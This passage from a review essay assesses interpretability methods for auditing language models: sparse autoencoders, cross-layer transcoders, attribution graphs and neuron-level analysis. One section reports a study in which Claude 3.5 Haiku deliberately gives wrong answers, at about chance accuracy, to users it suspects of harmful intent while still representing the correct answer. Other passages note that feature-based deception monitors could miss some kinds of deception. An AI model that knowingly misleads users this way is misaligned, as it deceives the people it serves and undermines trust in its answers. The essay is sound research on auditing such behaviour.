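The title overstates the evidence. Only six of the 68 layers had enough dictionary sizes to fit an irreducible term, and Zaher and colleagues don't know whether the remaining error would persist with an unlimited dictionary. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token by having an entry for every possible activation, but such a dictionary would explain nothing.

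### Which dictionary is the right one?

A list of a model's parts should not depend on the random seed used to produce it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights. They matched features between the SAEs and counted a match as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30% of them. In a small Pythia model, SAEs with 32,000 features shared 42%, and across nine seeds about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE.

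The overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds shrank as the dictionaries grew. We would expect it to increase if larger SAEs were getting closer to the true list of features. TopK SAEs, which did best on the artificial data with known features, were less consistent across seeds than the older ReLU design. Some of the unshared features still had accurate labels. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words.

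A larger experiment makes this look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Deleting the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones, even when the team deleted four times as many unstable features. The unstable features mostly responded to things like word fragments and punctuation. As a group, they also covered much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next, even though the individual features differed.

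That is reassuring about ordinary text but less so about safety, because a feature for something the model rarely does would have little effect on average predictions.

Dictionary size raises a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between SAEs of different sizes to see which ones added information. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. The smaller SAE had missed these features, including one for the phrase "make sure".

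But larger dictionaries also merge things that smaller ones represent separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe a blue square with two of six features, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the combined features, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. They concluded that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible parts, though they didn't test dictionaries as large as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

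In a related fault, absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some cases because more specific features cover them. In a model trained on children's stories, a small SAE had a feature for female words, including the name "Lily". In a larger SAE, a separate "Lily" feature appeared and the general one no longer responded to the name. Since "Lily" already implies "female", using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured absorption in features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is known, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. A monitor that relied on a general "deception" feature with this fault could miss the kinds of deception that have their own features.

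### Did better designs help?

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to prevent absorption. Their SAE has 65,536 features arranged in five nested sets. Each set, starting with the first 2,048 features and then the first 6,144, must reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest set has little room for a "Lily" feature, so it has to learn a general one that works for every name.

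With 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for a comparable standard SAE. The standard SAE needed three features on average to represent a first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train and explained 70% of the variance, down from 72%.

Better reconstruction didn't mean better features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but were better at detecting concepts with few features and, apparently, at removing one concept without disturbing others. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the other designs often got worse at these tasks, even though larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that larger dictionaries generally did better on the measures they used, so the effect of size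 depends partly on the test. Reconstruction can also mislead when an SAE's directions stay close to their random starting points. When Korznikov and colleagues put the output of such "soft-frozen" SAEs back into the language model, it predicted text about as well as with normal SAEs.

Some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has since weakened. It came from *SAEBench* (2025), which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built because researchers were relying too heavily on reconstruction and sparsity. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its measures. Two of them concern removing concepts, and Matryoshka SAEs had shown large gains on both. At some settings, scores on these two measures fell as an SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better, so Chanin recommends dropping them. When he compared four similar Matryoshka variants, only seven of 34 scores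 separated them reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

His audit doesn't cover the fall in absorption, which remains the best evidence for the design. But Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs only with other SAEs, so their results don't show that the new design would beat a linear probe.

Nesting also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will have the same features from one training run to the next, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. Gerasimov and colleagues had some success with a different fix. They pooled features from many seeds, removed duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE was more stable than a normal one and explained nearly as much variance.

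### A floor or an engineering shortfall?

Absorption looks like an engineering problem, since a modest change to the training objective removed most of it. Bussmann and colleagues think this means other faults may also have simple fixes. Judging by the pooling results, they seem partly right about seed dependence, at least in a small model. Whether tiling is also an engineering problem won't be clear until somebody measures how curved features behave in real models.

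The nonlinear error is the error most likely to persist however large dictionaries get, because it stayed level in the middle layers as they grew, and a better encoder barely reduced it. But this limit would apply to methods that use sums of a few fixed directions, and a method that allowed curved features might reduce the error further. The Einstein result suggests a different kind of limit, since more training cannot settle whether "Einstein" is one part or several if the answer depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

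Compute alone is therefore unlikely to make SAEs explain a frontier model fully. How long the delay lasts depends on when somebody finds a better way to decompose models, and nobody can predict that from the scaling curves.

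## Do attribution graphs avoid the problem or inherit it?

Attribution graphs could have the same faults as SAEs, because their features usually come from a learned sparse dictionary too. They are the main example in one reply to the SAE results, which is that the field has already moved on. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features caused which others, and the output, on a single prompt. It is supposed to show how the model got from the prompt to its answer, whereas an SAE lists what an activation contains.

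### Imitating a layer

SAE features are hard to link into causal chains. A feature that enters a block of neurons affects many of them, and whether each neuron passes the signal on depends on everything else in its input. The feature's effect on later features therefore changes from prompt to prompt. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders to get around this. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict a block's output from the block's input. Researchers can then substitute it for the block and trace one feature's effect on another without going through the neurons.

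Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the neurons in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. Training balances error against sparsity as in an SAE, but over all layers at once.

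The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. Models often strengthen one concept over several layers, and separate transcoders for each layer learn a new feature for it at each one. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed Copenhagen features only in the first layer.

### Building a graph

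Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder had 30 million features and imitated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Replacing the neurons' outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a "replacement model". Its errors compound from layer to layer, so for each prompt the team also builds a local version that adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and token. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They influence later features, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

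The model also has attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads, and a head's attention pattern sets how much each token draws on every earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues record the patterns from the real model and hold them fixed, along with some scaling factors. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

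Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature has three inputs. "Texas" is active at 4 with a weight of 0.5 and contributes 2. "Say a capital" is active at 3 with a weight of 0.4 and contributes 1.2. An error node, which represents the unexplained part, adds 0.5. The total is 3.7, of which "Texas" supplies 54% and the error node 14%.

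Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the ones with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups those that play the same role. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by suppressing or boosting features in that model.

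### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin".

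Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the real model weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features. When they activated those features on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

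The swap is better evidence than some of the other checks. The researchers hold the altered layers fixed during an intervention, so the direct effects on features in those layers match the graph automatically. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Anyone who suspected a "Texas" step could have looked for it with a linear probe. Lindsey and colleagues found something less obvious when Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had begun the second line. The team had expected it to choose the rhyme at the end of that line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made Haiku write a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a different planned word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. The team found features for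 planned words in only about half the poems, either because the dictionary lacked them or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

### How closely does a graph match the model?

The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original model, because the error nodes make up any difference. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, where it was at least 80% confident.

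They also measured the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features rather than from error nodes. In one example from the 18-layer model, that share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with separate transcoders.

A graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching the first feature off. To test the local replacement model more broadly, the team disturbed it and the original model in the same way and compared the results. The results were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but they made the match between the two models' results slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in size. The case studies use a looser test, in which the researchers usually change a whole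 group of features and report the layer where the intervention has the largest effect.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They write that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the method found nothing wrong with a model, they would count this as only "a very modest update" against the model being dangerous, because they might well have missed the problem.

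That is far from a full account. But these are successes in explaining single outputs from a model that people were using, and the SAE tests don't contradict them.

### Which faults of SAEs carry over?

Attribution graphs inherit the problem of reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Haiku left about 22% of the variance unexplained. Haiku refused when the team asked it, in scrambled spelling, for a macro that searches for passwords, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The team couldn't trace what had set off the refusal, though the graph did show where its explanation was missing. An auditor will often care most about strange inputs like this one, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

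Transcoders, which imitate a layer, seem to make errors about as large as those of SAEs, which copy an activation. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders with SAEs of identical design in an image-generating model. At equal sparsity, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs or slightly better in all six comparisons.

Features also split in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Grouping related features by hand hides the problem on one prompt, but makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on another, where different features from the group may be active.

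Addition shows how an attribution graph could miss the shape of a curved feature. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. In an August 2025 review of the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations write that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate features. Features like the one for 6 and 9 could then match the model's answer to each sum without showing how it represents numbers in general.

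Labels are also still a weak point. For addition, the team could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled many features when they had read only example texts. For instance, they had labelled the feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". They expect labels for something as vague as refusal to be much worse.

Interventions answer one of the doubts about SAEs. The experiments with random networks showed that clear labels can come from the structure of text alone, but intervening on a feature that merely reflected patterns in English would be unlikely to change a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This evidence covers only the features that somebody has tested. The poor results of SAEs on detection don't carry over to attribution graphs either, since those results came from probing for known concepts and the graphs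 are used to look for unknown causes.

### Steps that disappear

Cross-layer transcoders have a fault of their own, because the sparsity penalty can lead them to leave out steps in a network's computation. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand, with four on-or-off inputs, so they knew exactly how it worked. The first layer checked whether exactly one of the first two inputs was on, and did the same for the other two. The second layer combined the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table from inputs to answers, so its circuit left out the second step. Separate transcoders for each layer found both steps.

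The penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes equally to 16 layers therefore incurs about √16 = 4 times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while sixteen separate features would incur 16 times as much. This means training favours the shortcut, in which early features write directly to many later layers.

Lange and colleagues found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two methods also led to different explanations of how the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 recites the MIT software licence. The cross-layer transcoder made it look as if the model had simply memorised the text. The separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense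 verbs helping to produce the word "sell". Suppressing those features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer account could still be right about the licence, because nobody knows how Gemma does it. Their toy network also has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy. One commenter thought a missing step would matter only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing that. Lange and colleagues proposed penalising each layer's output separately. Another commenter had tried something similar on a different model and seen little change in how the features were spread over the layers.

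Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a small case of this in the Copenhagen example. Separate transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph hid this. Because the cross-layer method tends to skip steps, it probably didn't add a false "Texas" step to the Dallas result, but it may have exaggerated the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". This bias is a problem for auditors, because when a graph shows no hidden reasoning, the transcoder may simply have skipped it.

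### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", which is true but explains very little. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

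Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly fixed this. An attention head scores each earlier token (the key) against the current one (the query), and draws more information from tokens with higher scores. The score is $x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the activations at the two tokens. If each activation is a sum of features $v_i$ with strengths $a_i$, the score splits into one term for every pair of features, plus terms for the error and a constant offset:

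$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \dots$$

Listing the largest terms shows what made the head attend to a token. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the input to these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens where a "correct answer" feature was active. But error nodes hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

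Kamath and colleagues got these features by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. They had also tried two designs closer to the original graphs, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated. With the SAEs, however, the effects that pass through neurons are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt studied.

Circuit tracing continued after the bad results for SAEs, but it still used them. Attribution graphs don't require SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues note that the same steps work with a model's own neurons, although neurons did much worse than transcoders in their tests.

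### Why a model gives the wrong answer to a suspicious user

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it calls harm pressure. The study used 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku normally answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

Haiku's "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the model still represented which answer was right. The attention heads that normally fetch the correct answer often attended to the wrong one, so the problem arose earlier than it would have if Haiku had selected the right answer and swapped it at the last moment.

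One feature lowered attention to the correct option by interacting with features for harmful phrases inside the heads that select answers. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. In other texts, this feature is active when the model identifies a harmful request and offers an alternative. Pushing this feature alone to negative values brought accuracy back to 93%. Doing so only in the input to certain middle-layer heads worked equally well.

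This is a causal explanation of a behaviour that a safety team would want to know about, and it holds over more than a hundred prompts. But about nine of the 129 questions still went wrong. Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, although boosting it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Parts of the activations that the dictionary doesn't capture also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers had not worked out. Anthropic asks readers to treat the study as preliminary.

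The features came from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but covers several layers at once. The study doesn't compare the refusal feature with a steering vector made from labelled examples, which might have restored accuracy just as well. But a steering vector alone would not have shown that the refusal feature works by diverting attention.

### From short prompts to long tasks

Anthropic released an open-source version of the method in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and by August people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia. According to the joint review, replications on small open models reproduced many of the original findings, including the "Texas" step in Gemma 2 2B. But their graphs had uninterpretable parts and missing pieces, and in many cases had too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

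Researchers have since applied attribution graphs to multilingual models, in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), and to models that also take images, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Both studies still freeze attention, and the second relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic reported trying attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, then a new frontier model.

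There is much less evidence that attribution graphs can handle long reasoning or an agent's work over many steps. According to the joint review, contexts of thousands of tokens were an open question, and researchers understood very little about how models that reason at length before answering work internally.

A graph normally explains one token, and Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person needs one to two hours to get the overall picture, before any validation. At that rate, going through a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or five to ten years of full-time work. Researchers would graph only some of the tokens, but they would have to decide which ones matter. Graphs also grow with the length of the context. The Haiku transcoder has 235 active features per token on average, so a context of 10,000 tokens has over two million, although an algorithm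 can limit the graph to the most influential ones.

AI models could do much of the graph reading. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports results from short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B and makes no claim yet about long chains of reasoning. Faster reading would not remove the error nodes from the graphs. A complete set of graphs for a long task would still describe only one run of the model. The joint review calls graphs "execution traces". They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but they don't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

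## Can a model be read through its own neurons?

Researchers built SAEs and transcoders because they believed that a model's own neurons were unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief came from misread evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and some of the evidence was his own. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which popularized the best-known polysemantic neuron, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. If he is right, the setbacks of SAEs matter much less, because researchers can study the network directly, without a dictionary.

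### The neuron for cats and cars

The famous neuron, in an image-recognition model called InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. For years researchers treated it as a standard example of a network packing unrelated things together. When Cammarata went back to the pictures to look for something they had in common, he saw a V shape, which the pointed face of a cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. Nobody would predict those responses from the label "cats and cars", so the new reading does more than redescribe the old one. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a report on the site HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars,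 and that the V shape is what they share.

*Zoom In* introduced superposition with a different example, a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons, as if to store it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and so the network wasn't storing anything. He knows of no other published circuit that looks like a network storing a feature this way and recovering it later.

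His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts out detecting one pattern and during training extends to related patterns, then to patterns related to those. One language-model neuron began with the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" again.

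Under both theories, when a network has too few neurons, each one covers several things. These would be things that rarely occur together under superposition, and similar things under recursive generalization. Bricken and colleagues' calculation, in which a neuron lowers the loss by firing for both A and B, doesn't distinguish between the theories, because its four inputs have nothing in common and the loss is the same whichever two share the neuron. In a real network, later layers can often treat similar inputs alike, so merging those raises the loss less than merging dissimilar ones.

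Even if every famous polysemantic neuron turns out to have a sensible explanation, that won't refute superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but a network with room for all its features would also have polysemantic neurons if those features lay along directions other than its neurons. Overlap is also unavoidable where neurons write to the residual stream. A large language model can have over a million neurons but only a few thousand residual stream dimensions, so the neurons' output directions can't all be at right angles. Cammarata's claim is about the neurons themselves, before their outputs mix.

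### Retraining an old image model

The essay's best evidence against superposition is an experiment on InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. By his account, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, the deep layers were messy again. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mess, design changes that added no neurons shouldn't have removed it.

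He also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller models' neurons covered broader categories, so a small model had one neuron for cars where a large one had several for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, the smaller models' neurons should instead have mixed more unrelated things.

The experiment is a good test, but it covers an easy case. InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 categories, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons, enough for about one per category. A language model has to deal with far more subjects than any of its layers has neurons. The experiment shows that neurons can be unreadable for reasons other than superposition, but it doesn't settle whether superposition occurs in language models.

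Studies of older image models also found things that single neurons miss. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), SAEs trained on the model's early layers found curve detectors that no single neuron had shown, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Cammarata blames design faults in the late layers, so his explanation doesn't cover these early-layer results. The extra curve detectors could be tiling, however, since curves differ by angle. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image model, principal components gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than neurons. Neither study looked at a network with the newer design.

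### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Cammarata's main figure for language models is a count of "neuron poles", a term that depends on how neurons work in recent models. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative numbers close to zero. The first sum therefore acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second sum sets the size and sign of the activation $a$. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed output vector. If the first sum is 3, SiLU gives about 2.9. A second sum of 2 then gives an activation of about 5.7, and a second sum of −2 gives about −5.7. If the first sum is −3, the gate is nearly shut, and a second sum of 2 gives an activation of only about −0.3.

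A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. The positive pole adds $w$, the negative pole subtracts it, and quite different texts may activate each. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

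Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons, because a neuron that responds to a different thing at each pole counts as two clean poles. That is defensible, since later layers receive opposite signals from the two poles. The threshold below which the auditor ignores an activation matters more. Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and a Donald Trump neuron that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on this threshold and on what counts as "one thing", and advises against relying on any single score.

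Some of the apparent disorder in neurons came from poor tools. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because it often fired just before the word "boat", and the labelling tool used only the words before that point.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% overstates the progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL itself with modern AI tools, and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. Since the neurons in GPT-2 XL haven't changed since 2023, most of the rise must come from better tools and a looser standard, but the figures don't show how much comes from each.

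Neel Nanda thinks the standard is too loose. In *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, an IBTimes UK report, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Both men can be right about the same neuron. As Cammarata argues, the path from "iy" to "do it yourself" shows that the mixture isn't arbitrary. But an auditor who read the label "iy" would not expect the neuron to fire on "do it yourself", so for that auditor it has the same fault as the "living room" SAE feature that failed on French text. Knowing how a neuron developed helps people find a better label, but doesn't by itself make the neuron a good detector of anything.

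### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons have one clear advantage over any learned dictionary, which is that they leave no reconstruction error. The neurons in a layer add to the residual stream exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector, so there is nothing like the error nodes that hid part of Haiku's reasoning. But nearly every neuron has some activation on every token, so an explanation is only useful if a short list of neurons accounts for most of the effect.

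Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model can often be read through its own neurons. Circuits made of neurons were about as small and as faithful to the model as circuits made of SAE features. When the researchers repeated the task behind the Dallas example, they found that small groups of neurons carried out steps such as identifying the state a city is in, and that steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

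Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did much worse than transcoders in attribution graphs. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' result, because they compared neurons with SAEs, and cross-layer transcoders may give shorter circuits than either. But transcoders take a lot of compute to train, while using neurons requires no extra training.

For explaining a single output, this result matters more than the argument over superposition, because the parts of the explanation don't need to mean the same thing in every text the model reads.

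### How many neurons does a model need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, most neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

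In each layer, the chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons. The team kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so on average it performs almost as well with a small minority of these activations. As with the unstable SAE features, that average can hide serious damage to something the model rarely does.

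Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later ones used its output. They grouped firings with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some really were polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, and even a vague description can rule them out. Distinguishing Colorado from other western states would be harder. Heap and colleagues also showed that similar label-based scores can be high even for a network that has learned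 nothing.

In another test, the team switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. The guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. These results are harder to explain away because they show that the description captures something the neuron does, not just the examples the agents had read.

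All of this works best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The 73% figure also comes from strong activations, so we have much less evidence about the middle 94% of a neuron's activations. Each weak activation has little effect by itself, but the 2.9% rise in loss shows that they do have some effect together.

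testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results like these depend on the texts that researchers choose. People want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, and prompts with a new pattern that the model has to pick up as it reads. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The scrambled request that Haiku refused is a good example of the need for this, because descriptions of neurons could fail on the same kind of input without any error nodes to give warning.

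Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. A group that posts on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). They fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose steeply:

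| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share fits Cammarata's view that larger models have narrower neurons, which he expects to be easier to recognise. The rising number is a problem for anyone who wants to follow everything a model does on a token. That number probably overstates how many neurons matter, because the method keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which aren't always important. A better selection method might keep fewer. AI agents could also label a million neurons, and would only have to do it once per model. But no person could follow 286,000 neurons on one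 token, so people would have to rely on an AI's summary of what those neurons did.

The group also found that the headline figure of 7.8% depends on leaving out the shared expert. With it included, the model that Goodfire tested was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss, which is still sparse.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. They also plan a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

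### Looking at what a neuron writes

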